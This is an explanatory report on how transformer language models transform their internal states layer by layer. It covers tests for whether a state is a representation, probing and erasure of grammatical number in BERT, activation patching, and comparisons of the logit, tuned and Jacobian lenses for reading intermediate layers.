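# How language models transform their internal representations layer by layer, and what this shows about cognition

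## How a transformer works layer by layer, and what representing and reasoning each require

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large amount of text to predict how a text continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, nearly all of which use a design called the transformer. A transformer turns each piece of its input into a long list of numbers, then rewrites that list in a series of steps, called layers, before it makes a prediction. The lists between the first step and the last are the model's internal states. Researchers can record and change any number in these lists, which nobody can do with a living brain. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability use this access to work out how models produce their behaviour.

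Cognitive scientists have long explained intelligent behaviour by supposing that a mind holds representations and computes with them. Anyone can check such an explanation against the internal workings of a language model. These checks differ in what they establish, because a state can carry information that the model never uses, and even when the model does use it, it may not be reasoning.

### From text to prediction

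A language model works with a fixed vocabulary of tokens, each a word or part of a word. In training, it learns to assign a probability to every possible next token given the tokens so far, written as P(tokenᵢ | token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁) in *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026). To generate text, the model computes these probabilities, chooses a token using them, adds it to the end of the input, and repeats the process. Each prediction requires one run through all the layers, called a forward pass.

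*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a study of Anthropic's Claude models, includes the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The correct continuation is "8". Producing it seems to require two facts, that spiders spin webs and that spiders have eight legs, but the word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

Models differ in how they divide text, but suppose that each of the eleven words is one token. A lookup table called the embedding gives each token a starting vector, which is an ordered list of numbers. The list has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, according to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Context has not yet had any effect, so the vector for "webs" is the same here as it would be in a sentence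 about webs of lies.

A transformer's layers add context to each token's representation. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feedforward part, which processes each token's representation separately. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 96 layers.

The attention part consists of several heads that run in parallel. Let xᵢ be the current state of token i. A head multiplies xᵢ by one learned matrix to get a query, qᵢ = W_Q xᵢ, and multiplies the state of each token j that token i can attend to by another to get a key, kⱼ = W_K xⱼ. The dot product of qᵢ and kⱼ measures how well they match, and a function called softmax turns these scores into positive weights Aᵢⱼ that add up to one, with better matches getting more weight. The head then computes a value vⱼ = W_V xⱼ for each of these tokens, takes the weighted average rᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼvⱼ, multiplies it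 by an output matrix W_O, and adds the result to the state of token i. Suppose a head at the final "is" gives "webs" a weight of 0.6, "legs" 0.3 and the remaining tokens 0.1 in total. The head then adds information to "is" that comes mostly from the state of "webs". The matrices stay fixed after training, but the model computes new weights Aᵢⱼ for every text.

In a model that generates text from left to right, the state at each token can depend only on that token and earlier ones. In the example, "animal" comes before "that spins webs", so the state at "animal" cannot contain anything about webs, at any layer. If the model identifies the animal as a spider, it must do so at "spins", "webs" or "is".

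The feedforward part takes one token's state and computes weighted sums of its entries, typically four times as many sums as there are entries. It passes each sum through a simple nonlinear function, then combines the results into a new vector of the original length. A common function is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero. Without a nonlinear function, a stack of feedforward steps would be equivalent to a single matrix multiplication.

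Neither part overwrites the state that it works on. Each adds its output to what is already there, and the teaching notes in Northeastern University's *Week 1* accordingly write the whole model as a running sum:

x₀ = embed(token)

x₁ = x₀ + attention₁(x₀) + feedforward₁(x₀)

x₂ = x₁ + attention₂(x₁) + feedforward₂(x₁)

and so on up to output = unembed(x_final). The equations simplify a little. In the design that Elhage and colleagues describe, the attention part adds its output first and the feedforward part works on the updated state. They call the running total the residual stream. Whatever one layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it, and they report hints that some components do little else, taking in a piece of information and adding its negative.

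Interpreting the residual stream takes special methods for two reasons. First, rotating the whole space of states, together with every matrix that acts on it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. The 57th entry therefore need not mean anything by itself, so researchers look for directions, which are fixed patterns across many entries. Second, many more neurons contribute to the stream than it has entries. Halfway through a 50-layer model, 25 feedforward parts have added their outputs, each with four times as many neurons as the stream has entries, for a total of 100 times as many. Information about many different things must therefore share the same numbers.

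The running sum can also be misleading. In a note, John Hewitt of Columbia University asks what the residual stream is supposed to be linear with respect to. A late state is exactly the sum of the earlier contributions, but each contribution depends nonlinearly on the state its layer received. Subtracting layer 5's contribution from the final sum is therefore different from running the model without layer 5, because removing the layer would change the input to every later layer and so change what each one adds. Later layers likewise respond to the change in any experiment that alters a state partway through.

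After the last layer, a fixed matrix called the unembedding turns the final state into one score for each token in the vocabulary, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. For the example prompt, only the final state at "is" matters here, because the model uses it to predict the next token. Elhage and colleagues consider a model with no layers, where the embedding leads directly into the unembedding. Such a model can learn only which token tends to follow which, so it would make the same prediction after every "is" in every text. In the example, the layers must therefore have brought the information that makes "8" likely into the state at "is".

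### Base models, assistants and two routes to the same answer

Developers train a chatbot in two stages. Pretraining on next-token prediction, often over trillions of words, produces a base model, which continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. Post-training then adapts it, first with curated examples of prompts and good responses, and then with rankings in which people favour its helpful, honest and harmless outputs. A base model continues the spider prompt as if it were the opening of a document. A post-trained model usually receives the prompt inside a conversation format and may answer with a whole sentence. Both have embeddings, attention, feedforward parts and a residual stream, but post-training changes the numbers in the matrices and therefore the states that a given text produces.

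Post-training also teaches the most advanced models to write out a chain of thought before answering. Such a model can write the word "spider" and then read it as an ordinary token in the next forward pass. If it has to give the number immediately, any identification of the animal must happen within the layers of a single forward pass, so short prompts of this kind are a good place to look for unwritten steps.

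Knowing a language model's training objective is not enough to know how the trained model arrives at a given output. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for inferring, from the fact that a model was trained to predict tokens, that predicting tokens is all it does. This inference leaves out post-training and treats the objective that shaped a system as a full description of what the system does. They do accept that facts about the untrained architecture can prove some limits, since complexity theory puts bounds on what a transformer can compute.

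A model could answer the spider prompt in at least two ways. It might first identify the animal and then retrieve its number of legs. Or it might have learned that "8" is likely when "legs" and "webs" appear close together, much as a model can learn to produce "cat" after "Curiosity killed the". Both routes produce the same token with the same confidence, so we cannot distinguish them from the output. Rewording the question helps somewhat, because a shallow association may fail where a two-step process would not, but even a long run of correct answers could come from a more sophisticated shortcut. Looking inside the model can tell us more, provided we know what we would have to find there.

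### What it takes to represent something

Engineers often call any internal state a representation. In that sense every layer represents something by definition, and the word explains nothing. Philosophers of cognitive science want it to do more. If a system represents a property, then it should be true that the system would have failed at its task had it not done so. Millière and Buckner find that naturalistic theories of representation have converged on two conditions:

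- The information condition: the state reliably carries information about the feature, because instances of the feature reliably cause the state.
- The use condition: that information helps to guide later processing and behaviour, so that altering the state changes the behaviour in a way that makes sense given what the state is about.

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns these conditions into experimental tests. The model is divided at some layer, so that the part below produces a state and the part above turns that state into an output. The test for information uses a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a property from the state and then tested on new examples. The mutual information between the property and the state is the uncertainty about the property minus the uncertainty that remains once the state is known. The probe's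 average error (its cross-entropy loss) can't be smaller than that remaining uncertainty. If singular and plural subjects are equally common, for example, there is one bit of uncertainty about number, so an average loss of 0.1 bits means that the state carries at least 0.9 bits of information about number. A failed probe is only weak evidence that the information is missing, since a better probe might have succeeded.

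Testing whether the model uses information takes more care, because nobody knows in advance how the layers above the cut extract it. Harding therefore treats successful probes as stand-ins for those layers. The experimenter alters the state so that every plausible probe for the property becomes less certain, while probes for other properties keep giving the same predictions. If the output then gets worse in the expected way, the model was using the information. For example, suppose a model continues "the man with the children" with "is" at 99 per cent and "are" at 1 per cent. Erasing number should push both towards 50 per cent. If the model instead switches to "was" at 99 per cent and "were" at 1 per cent, the intervention has changed the output, but the model still has the number right, so the change is no evidence that the erased information was number.

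No real experiment fully meets these conditions, because researchers cannot train every possible probe, and properties that share a vector are hard to alter one at a time. Harding therefore treats the definitions as an ideal that experiments approach to varying degrees, so a claim about representation can have stronger or weaker support.

A representation should be able to be wrong, but a state can carry information and be used without meeting this condition. In an old example, flies cause a state in a frog's nervous system that triggers a snap of the tongue, and occasionally a bee causes it too. If the state represents whatever causes it, then it represents "fly or bee", and the frog never makes a mistake. The usual solution is to appeal to the state's function. Evolution selected the state for its role in catching flies, so it represents flies and is in error when a bee causes it. Training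 can similarly give a language model's internal states functions. Millière and Buckner think that next-token prediction puts strong pressure on these states to track the grammatical roles of words, which gives them a function they can fail to perform. They think it is less obvious that the same training gives any state the function of tracking spiders rather than the word "spider", but they point to arguments that post-training for factual accuracy may do so.

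Researchers disagree about whether a state must be capable of error to count as a representation. Harding includes this criterion because, in Harding's view, representations should explain a system's successes and misrepresentations should explain its failures. *Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects it because neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything alone. For example, a model can hold the right value and still fail at a later step. Herrmann and Levinstein, in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), already require belief-like states to be accurate, so they call Harding's criterion redundant for their purposes. Millière and Buckner take a middle position. They hold that once a theory has settled what a state is supposed to be about, researchers can test whether particular mistakes come from that state having the wrong value, but the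 test cannot determine what counts as correct.

This disagreement makes little difference to how we judge experiments, because all parties can accept a repaired error as further evidence that a model uses a state in the proposed way. A more practically important objection is that Harding defines representation relative to a task. *Representation in large language models* considers this a drawback in a general theory, but not a serious fault given Harding's aims. Under this definition, evidence that a model uses information in one task is only weak evidence that it uses the same information in another.

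### Grammatical number as a worked case

Harding, like Millière and Buckner, illustrates the tests with grammatical number, for which most of the experimental work has already been done. An English verb agrees with its subject in number, so "The boy that holds the keys goes to the movies" needs "goes", not "go", even though the plural "keys" is closer to the verb. A model that chooses the right verb form in such sentences must obtain the subject's number from somewhere.

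*Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) studies BERT, an older transformer with 12 layers. BERT fills in a blank in a sentence instead of predicting the next token, and each token can attend to the tokens both before and after it. The researchers blanked out the verb in sentences from Wikipedia and counted an answer as correct when BERT gave the right verb form a higher probability than the wrong one.

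Lasri and colleagues began with a probe that takes a state r, a list of 768 numbers, computes a weighted sum θ·r + b, and converts it into a probability that the word is singular. At nouns and visible verbs, the probe removed nearly all uncertainty about grammatical number in every layer. At a blanked-out verb, the state starts with no information about grammatical number and gains it over roughly the first seven layers. The information condition therefore holds, but Lasri and colleagues say explicitly that this is necessary for the model to use the information and doesn't establish that it does.

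The researchers then removed the information about number that a linear probe could find in the states. The vector θ marks the direction along which the probe separates singular from plural. They subtracted each state's component along θ, replacing r with r − (θ·r/|θ|²)θ, so that the probe could no longer tell the two apart. Other directions may still encode number, so they trained a new probe on the altered states, removed its direction too, and repeated this until no linear probe could find number. BERT's accuracy on agreement fell most where the removal left the least information about number in later layers.

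Removing any directions from a state might hurt performance simply by damaging the state, so two controls are needed. The first removed random directions as a baseline. The second is more convincing. The directions for number in verbs differ from those for number in nouns, and removing the verb directions at the noun, or the noun directions at the blanked verb, had little effect. The measure compares only two forms of the same verb, so it would miss many side effects on the rest of BERT's prediction. Even so, the controls make this good evidence that BERT uses the number directions.

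The same interventions show when the information moves. Erasing number at the noun hurts agreement only up to layer 8, and erasing it at the blanked verb hurts only after layer 9. This suggests that number has moved from the noun to the verb by then. To trace the path, Lasri and colleagues blocked attention. Blocking it in a single layer had almost no effect. Blocking the direct link from the verb to the noun across a range of layers lowered accuracy by about 10 points, while keeping every token from attending to the noun lowered it by up to 40. Most of the information therefore travels through other words in the sentence.

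The remaining test is for error, and Millière and Buckner describe its steps. A researcher finds a sentence with a singular subject for which the model wrongly predicts a plural verb, then checks whether the probe also classifies the internal state as plural. If it does, the researcher shifts the state until the probe classifies it as singular, leaves everything else unchanged, and lets the forward pass continue. If the model now predicts a singular verb, it probably erred because its state had the wrong value for number. Lasri and colleagues did not run this test on BERT, but they cite a 2018 study by Giulianelli and colleagues, including Harding, which used probes on an older kind of network both to investigate and to improve how it handles agreement.

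Harding applies the same logic to an invented case. Suppose BERT classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and someone proposes that this is because it misrepresents "waltzes" as a verb. If so, correcting the part of speech in BERT's internal state should make it rate the sentence as more acceptable. If the rating doesn't change, either the explanation is wrong or the correction was made in the wrong place.

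### From a used state to a mechanism

We can know that BERT uses grammatical number without knowing how it produces agreement. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) sets out what more we would need to know. The paper reports no new experiment and argues from earlier cases, many of them in neuroscience. It is useful because it separates several claims that a single striking result can seem to prove together.

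A system can contain information that it doesn't use. This is as clear in the human visual system as in any neural network. Researchers can decode the category of an object someone sees from activity across broad parts of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorise the object.

Showing that a model uses a component does not establish the component's causal role. When experimenters briefly silence one song region in a zebra finch, the bird's singing breaks down at once, but after permanent damage to the same region the singing recovers. The sudden silencing disrupts circuits further along, which can make it look as if the silenced region itself produces song. Similarly, when researchers remove an attention head from a transformer, later components partly compensate, by an amount that varies with the input. The size of the effect therefore depends on both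 the removed head and how later components respond. To identify a component's role, Hu and colleagues want researchers to state beforehand what operation it performs, and to derive from that which quantities an intervention should change, where, and which it should leave alone.

Even a full list of roles would not show how they depend on one another. For example, a region of the mouse brain that prepares movements has a half in each hemisphere. When experimenters briefly silenced one half, its activity soon returned to the pattern it would have had without the interruption, but when they silenced both, the pattern did not return before the end of the delay period. Both results were needed to show that each half can sustain the plan and restore it in the other.

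A mechanism found in one setting may not hold in others. Hu and colleagues cite work in which an algorithm stays much the same throughout training and across model sizes, while the particular components that carry it out change. A description of the algorithm can therefore still hold when a description of the specific components does not.

The method of measurement also affects the result. For example, the effect of replacing a state with one from a different run can depend on how the experimenter chose the replacement and scored the outcome. The unit of explanation, whether a neuron, a direction, a circuit or a whole population of neurons, is itself a hypothesis. In the prefrontal cortex, researchers can still decode the details of a task after excluding every neuron that responds selectively to them, so a study of single neurons would have missed where the information was. Later findings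 can lead researchers to reconsider the unit they chose, so Hu and colleagues do not want their principles used as a checklist in fixed order.

In the spider prompt, for example, a probe might find "spider" in the state at "webs", and removing it might lower the probability of "8". These results would not show whether later layers use this information to identify the animal or whether it merely raises the probability of "8" directly. They also would not show whether a later component depends on it to retrieve the number of legs, or whether any of this holds for other animals and other models.

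### A working standard for reasoning

Philosophers disagree about what reasoning requires. Some say that a thinker reasons only if it takes the premises to support the conclusion, a requirement that belongs to the debate about understanding. The following sections use this report's own, weaker standard, which experiments on internal states can test: a model reasons when it derives an intermediate result, a later step operates on that result, and changing the result changes the answer in the way expected from that operation.

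The final clause draws mostly on the theory of causal abstraction, which *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) uses to explain when a physical system carries out a given computation. Under this theory, the system's successive states must match those of the computation, and the two must also behave alike under intervention. Changing the system and then translating the outcome into the terms of the computation must give the same result as translating the change first and then running the computation. An early view required only matching states, but critics objected that with enough ingenuity one can find such matches almost anywhere.

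Their toy example is a circuit with four binary inputs. Variable B₁ is 1 if the first two inputs match, B₂ is 1 if the last two match, and the output C is 1 if B₁ and B₂ match. A small neural network takes the same four inputs, and two of its units compute ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). Both units are zero exactly when the first two inputs match, so the pair is a candidate for B₁. To test this, we run the network on 0, 0, 0, 0, where everything matches and C is 1. We then run it on 1, 0, 0, 0, where the two units have the values 1 and 0, and copy those values into the first run. In the circuit, this corresponds to setting B₁ to 0 while B₂ stays at 1, which changes C to 0. The network's output changes the same way. Researchers call this an interchange intervention or activation patching.

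The proposed computation for the spider prompt has two steps, finding the animal that fits the description and then looking up its number of legs. If the model works this way, and researchers replace the state that stands for "spider" with the corresponding state for "dog" without changing the prompt, the answer should become "4". It is hard to see how a direct association between "webs", "legs" and "8" could produce that answer. If the answer stayed at "8", that would suggest that the model reached it by another route or that the researchers altered the wrong state. A jumble of unlikely tokens would show that the state matters, but not what it does.

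However, this standard depends on how the intermediate result is chosen. Geiger and colleagues describe another circuit, which computes the final answer directly from all four inputs and then copies it to the output. By redefining one of its variables as a combination of two others, they convert it exactly into the circuit with B₁ and B₂. An investigator who can define the intermediate result in any way can therefore find one in a system that has no separate step for it. Investigators can guard against this by identifying the state independently before they intervene, using a probe or one of the lens methods that translate a state into words, for example.

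Exact matches are also rare outside toy networks. Millière and Buckner note that the circuits found in trained models usually fit a simple algorithm only approximately, and some seem to be collections of rules of thumb with no single algorithm behind them. They still see value in an approximate fit if it predicts how the model will behave on new inputs and under new interventions. In practice, researchers therefore need to check how often, across a set of prompts, the altered state leads to the answer that the proposed operation predicts, and what happens in the remaining cases.

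## Reading intermediate layers as words

Before researchers can replace "spider" with "dog" inside a model, they have to find the part of its state that represents "spider". They can use a probe for this only if they have already thought to look for spiders. A lens gives every token in the vocabulary a score based on an intermediate state, so researchers can read the highest-scoring tokens as a rough description of that state without first guessing what it represents. The three main lenses all end with the model's own unembedding, but they differ in what they do to the state beforehand, which can determine whether "spider" or "8" scores highest.

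### The logit lens

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist described the simplest lens in *interpreting GPT* (2020). The logit lens takes the model's last step, which rescales the final state (normalisation) and applies the unembedding matrix W_U and softmax, and uses it on the state h_ℓ at an earlier layer ℓ:

logit lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(h_ℓ))

The result is the prediction that the model would make if all the remaining layers added nothing to the residual stream.

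A toy model shows how the logit lens can go wrong. Suppose the vocabulary contains only "spider" and "eight", with unembedding vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the state at a middle layer is (0, 2). The score for each token is the dot product of its vector with the state, so "spider" scores 0 and "eight" scores 2. If we ignore normalisation, the logit lens gives "eight" a probability of e²/(e⁰ + e²) = 7.39/8.39, or about 88 per cent. But if the later layers swap the two entries, here by adding (2, −2), the final state is (2, 0) and the model gives "spider" a probability of about 88 per cent. The logit lens favoured the wrong token because it read the middle state in the coordinates of the final layer.

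A real model could also rotate its states at every layer and still perform the same computation, as nostalgebraist points out, and the lens would then produce nonsense. Two features of GPT-2 may discourage this. Each layer adds to the existing state, so it can easily learn to leave most of that state unchanged, and training penalises large weights, which favours many small changes over a few big ones. When nostalgebraist applied the lens to a 48-layer GPT-2 processing the abstract of the GPT-3 paper, the intermediate guesses were often wrong but sensible. After "GPT-3, an", they included "enormous" and "massive". After "model with 175", an early guess was "million", where the abstract has "billion".

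The method works less well on some other models, as Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) showed in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*. On one text, the logit lens gave no interpretable predictions for GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21. On BLOOM and OPT-125M, the lens's top token was often the input token in more than half the layers. The lens is also biased towards some tokens whatever the text. To measure this bias, the researchers averaged each token's probability over many texts and compared the lens's averages with the model's own. At most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, they differed by 4 to 5 bits. By the same measure, the final predictions of two related models, one with 160 million parameters and one with 12 billion, differed by only 0.0068 bits.

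### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues proposed learning a correction for each layer before applying the unembedding:

tuned lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ))

The matrix A_ℓ converts the state into the coordinates of the final layer, and the constant vector b_ℓ accounts for what the later layers add on average. The researchers leave the model unchanged and adjust A_ℓ and b_ℓ until the lens's probabilities match the model's final ones as closely as possible. They measure the mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. In the toy model, training would make A_ℓ swap the two entries, so the tuned lens would correctly give "spider".

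On models with up to 20 billion parameters, the tuned lens predicted the next token much better than the logit lens, and with far less bias. A lens trained on the base model LLaMA 13B also worked on Vicuna 13B, a chat model made from it. On a set of assistant conversations, there was no significant difference between this lens and one trained on Vicuna itself, which suggests that post-training had changed little of what the lens relies on.

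"Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens" also tests whether the lens relies on information that the model uses. The test finds the directions whose removal most changes the lens's output, then removes the same directions from the model's state. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the effects on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89. This is good evidence that the lens does not depend on irrelevant parts of the state. But it does not show that the lens's output tokens describe what the state represents at that layer, because the lens is trained only to match the model's final output. For example, if a state represents "spider" and the model is about to write "8", the lens is trained to output "8".

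### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced a new lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the study that contains the spider prompt. The lens is meant to identify what an intermediate state makes the model more likely to say, now or later. It is based on calculating how much each entry of the final state changes when one entry of the intermediate state changes very slightly. The table of all these rates of change is called the Jacobian.

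In the toy model, raising the second entry of the middle state by 0.1 raises only the first entry of the final state, also by 0.1. Raising the first entry of the middle state by 0.1 raises only the second entry of the final state, by the same amount. The Jacobian J is therefore the matrix that swaps the two entries, so J(0, 2) = (2, 0). Applying the unembedding to (2, 0) gives "spider" a probability of 88 per cent, which matches the model's output.

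In a real model, the rates of change depend on the text, because the later layers are nonlinear. A state at one token also affects the model's output at later tokens, which can attend to it. The researchers therefore average over both:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t over prompts, positions t, and positions t′ ≥ t

Jacobian lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

Researchers obtain one matrix, J_ℓ, for each layer, using a thousand 128-token sequences of text like that used in pretraining. Replacing J_ℓ with the identity matrix, which leaves a state unchanged, gives the logit lens. Each row of W_U J_ℓ is a direction in the residual stream that corresponds to one token, so researchers can also use it to alter the state.

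Averaging over many texts is meant to separate a model's general tendency to say a word from its use of that word's meaning in one context. Adding the spider direction to a state may raise the probability of "8" in a question about legs, but it should not do so in most other texts. The average therefore dilutes the link to "8" and keeps any effect the direction has across texts.

*Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) works out when this average summarizes the later layers well. If the states are normally distributed, the average Jacobian equals the slope of the best linear prediction of present and later final states from the intermediate one. Otherwise the two can differ widely. Suppose a state has a single entry, which is 3 in a quarter of cases and −1 in the rest, and the later layers apply ReLU. The output responds to small changes only when the entry is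 3, so the average slope is 0.25. But the best line passes through (−1, 0) and (3, 3), so its slope is 0.75.

This result makes the Jacobian lens look more like the tuned lens than its construction suggests, since both can be seen as linear predictions of something the model will do. Gurnee and colleagues discuss the same theorem and note that it holds only approximately, because real states are not normally distributed and the output depends on more than one state. The second reason matters more for the comparison, because a Jacobian measures the effect of changing one token's state while the other tokens' states at that layer stay fixed, whereas a trained predictor can also use correlations between those states and the one it reads.

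### Do layers refine a prediction step by step?

The gradual improvement that nostalgebraist saw in GPT-2 fits the hypothesis of iterative inference, in which the model has a provisional prediction of the next token from early on and each layer improves it a little. Belrose and colleagues found that the tuned lens's predictions tend to converge smoothly on the final one in later layers. This supports the hypothesis less than it seems to, because they trained the lens at every layer to match the final prediction, which gets easier as fewer layers remain.

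Their other tests do not depend on a lens. They calculated the direction in which a small change to the state would increase the model's error fastest, and compared it with what each layer adds. In every layer of Pythia 6.9B, the layer's contribution pointed at least slightly against that direction, and so towards lower error, at least 95 per cent of the time. The alignment was weak, never exceeding 0.05 on a scale where 1 means that two directions are identical or exactly opposite. Chance cannot explain the result, because random directions in a space of this size would align far more weakly, with only one in twenty pairs scoring below −0.0006. However, most of what each layer adds lies in other directions, and this test does not show what that part does.

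The same researchers then removed each of the model's 32 layers, one at a time. Removing the first ruined its predictions, but removing any other made almost no difference. This is consistent with neighbouring layers making small changes to a shared state. But average performance on ordinary text can hide damage to rarer computations that need a particular layer.

If layers refine a guess, the model should settle on its answer earlier for easier questions, and there is some evidence that it does. For Pythia 12B, the researchers recorded the layer after which the tuned lens's top answer stopped changing. They compared this with a measure of difficulty, how long the model took to learn that answer in training. The two were positively correlated on all 11 tasks they report, though the correlations ranged from 0.16 to 0.66.

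Some cases fit the hypothesis less well. In one of nostalgebraist's examples, a phrase that introduces the word "plasma" appears twice. GPT-2 correctly repeats "plasma" the second time, but the word reaches the top of the readout only in the last layers. Later layers can also make an answer worse. Halawi and colleagues found that when a prompt contains examples with wrong answers, several models are more accurate at an intermediate layer than at the end, and Belrose and colleagues extended this finding to BLOOM and GPT-Neo. The later layers may well be improving the prediction of the text even as the answers become less accurate, since the prompt makes a wrong answer likely to come next.

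The most serious difficulty for the view that layers refine a next-token prediction is that some intermediate steps are not guesses at the next token. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, which it answered correctly. In the Jacobian lens, 21 reached the top of the ranking first, then 42, and 49 only in the final layers. The number 21 is hard to describe as a rough version of 49, so it is more plausible that layers refine the prediction in much ordinary text, while some of them also compute results that the prediction needs.

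### Which lens finds the unspoken steps?

A lens that follows the developing prediction may therefore not show how the model arrives at it. Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on a prompt where Claude needs to identify Mars to reach the answer "red". The Jacobian lens gives "color", then "Mars", then "red" at successive depths. The logit lens also gives "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but in the lower ones it gives fragments such as "vah" and "valea". The tuned lens gives "red" from 38 per cent of the way through the model onwards. At some layers "Mars" appears further down its list, below words the model is likely to output.

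They then tested six sets of prompts with known intermediate concepts, including multi-step facts, arithmetic, rhymes and misspelled words. They counted a concept as found if it was among a lens's top k tokens at any layer, and combined the results across many values of k. The Jacobian lens did best on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest for multi-step facts and word associations and larger for the rest. The tuned lens came last overall and found almost nothing in the rhyme and association prompts, where the next token was only a line break or a full stop.

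The ranking reverses when the test is agreement with the model's own next-token prediction. The tuned lens is best at every depth, as expected from its training, and the Jacobian lens is worse than the logit lens through most of the network. Gurnee and colleagues consider this a strength, because the directions that best predict the output differ from those that best reveal how the model computes it. Their interventions support this view. On multi-step prompts, removing the Jacobian lens's direction for an intermediate concept changed the output about twice as much as removing either other lens's direction, and swaps along it more often produced the expected new answer.

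The comparison also showed that in the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5's layers, nearly all of the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens comes from the constant b_ℓ, while the matrix A_ℓ has almost no effect. Because b_ℓ is the same for every text, it can improve predictions only by reflecting which tokens are common overall. A better score at these depths is therefore not evidence that the lens has extracted information from the state.

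### What a list of tokens leaves out

All three lenses can show only single tokens. When Claude reads a transcript about blackmail, the Jacobian lens shows "black" and "ext", and for photosynthesis it shows "phot". Readers may not recognise the whole word from these fragments unless they already suspect it. Gurnee and colleagues built a "template lens" for about 12,700 common words to address this. For each word, Claude wrote passages that stop just before the word would appear, and the researchers averaged the model's states at those points, then adjusted for what the states have in common and how they vary. The template lens worked about equally well for words of one to four tokens, while the Jacobian lens did much worse as words got longer. But the template lens sometimes jumps to the answer in early layers, as the tuned lens does, and researchers must choose its vocabulary in advance.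 Methods that translate a state into free text don't need a preset vocabulary, but they can add content that the state doesn't contain.

Even with a perfect vocabulary, a readout would not show how concepts relate to each other. A readout with "spider", "legs" and "eight" does not show whether the model has computed that spiders have eight legs or has only represented three related words.

In roughly the first third of the network, the Jacobian lens produces mostly noise. Gurnee and colleagues do not know whether these layers contain nothing that the model could put into words or whether the lens fails to read it. Yan and colleagues give a reason why the lens might fail there. In Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, the errors from nonlinear layers and from states that are not normally distributed both shrink as the layer being read gets closer to the output, so the average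 Jacobian is least reliable in the earliest layers. The lens could therefore miss early content, but this finding is not evidence that such content exists.

The R-lens, a variant of the Jacobian lens, changes how gradients pass backwards through the network so that fewer errors build up. Its developers report clearer readouts from early layers. *U-Space* (2026), a study of uncertainty in language models, compared the two lenses on its own task and found that the R-lens was no better in the early layers. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) notes that the R-lens can make different directions stand out but has the same vocabulary, so it does not solve the problem of long words.

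In the last layers, the Jacobian lens adds little because its readouts "collapse towards the model's output", according to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). In the middle layers, Gurnee and colleagues can usually make sense of the top tokens, but at some positions they can't. These tokens might be noise from the averaging, fragments of concepts with no single-token name, or real content that people fail to recognise. The researchers have not measured how often this happens, so a published set of striking readouts gives little idea of how many unhelpful ones a new user should expect.

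### Replications on open models

An independent replication on GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium failed. It measured how high each lens ranked the token the model went on to predict, using 60 prompts. The Jacobian lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested in the small model and at 22 of 23 in the medium one. At the remaining layer, the two lenses differed by one rank. Fitting the Jacobian lens on 150 sequences instead of 30 made little difference.

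This is less of a contradiction than it seems, because next-token agreement is also where the Jacobian lens does worst on Claude. The replication also didn't test whether the lens could find unspoken steps, and it used GPT-2, a model on which the logit lens works well. But the Jacobian lens also did worse at predicting each of the next five tokens, which is harder to dismiss because the lens is built to take later outputs into account.

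The replication was most useful for exposing a weakness in the measure, average rank. When the experimenter kept only the largest 1 per cent of the entries in J_ℓ, the Jacobian lens beat the logit lens at 7 of 11 layers. But only nine different tokens ranked first across all 60 prompts, and all were filler such as commas and spaces. Common tokens are often the right prediction, so a lens can get a good average rank by listing them regardless of the text. A fair test should report how much the top tokens vary between prompts and compare each lens with a fixed list of common tokens.

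In another experiment on GPT-2 medium, the average Jacobian gave too much weight to grammar and punctuation. Adding a multiple of the identity matrix to J_ℓ improved next-token agreement, which at layer 12 reached 0.294, slightly above the logit lens's 0.275. Using the identity matrix alone gives the logit lens, so the modified lens is a mixture of the Jacobian lens and the logit lens. This shows that the Jacobian can improve the logit lens on this model, but again only for predicting the next token.

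Comparing two lenses can mislead in a similar way. *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training*, a published collection of fitted lenses, includes one for a model with random weights. The cosine similarity between its directions and those of the fully trained model's lens is 0.509, where 1 would mean identical directions. The untrained model appears to share much of the trained model's structure because both pass most of the residual stream straight through. After subtracting that shared part, the similarity is 0.008.

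Results on newer open models are more encouraging. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring models' internal states, applied the Jacobian lens to a Qwen model as it answered a version of the spider question, and the top entry was "spiders". But this is one chosen example, so it doesn't show how often the method succeeds. Readers can try other prompts, since Neuronpedia offers fitted lenses for models from the Gemma, Llama, GPT-OSS and Qwen families. An amateur can also fit a lens to a small model. *The Jacobian lens*, an online tutorial, describes fitting one to Qwen3.5-0.8B with 100 prompts, which took about 11 hours on a laptop.

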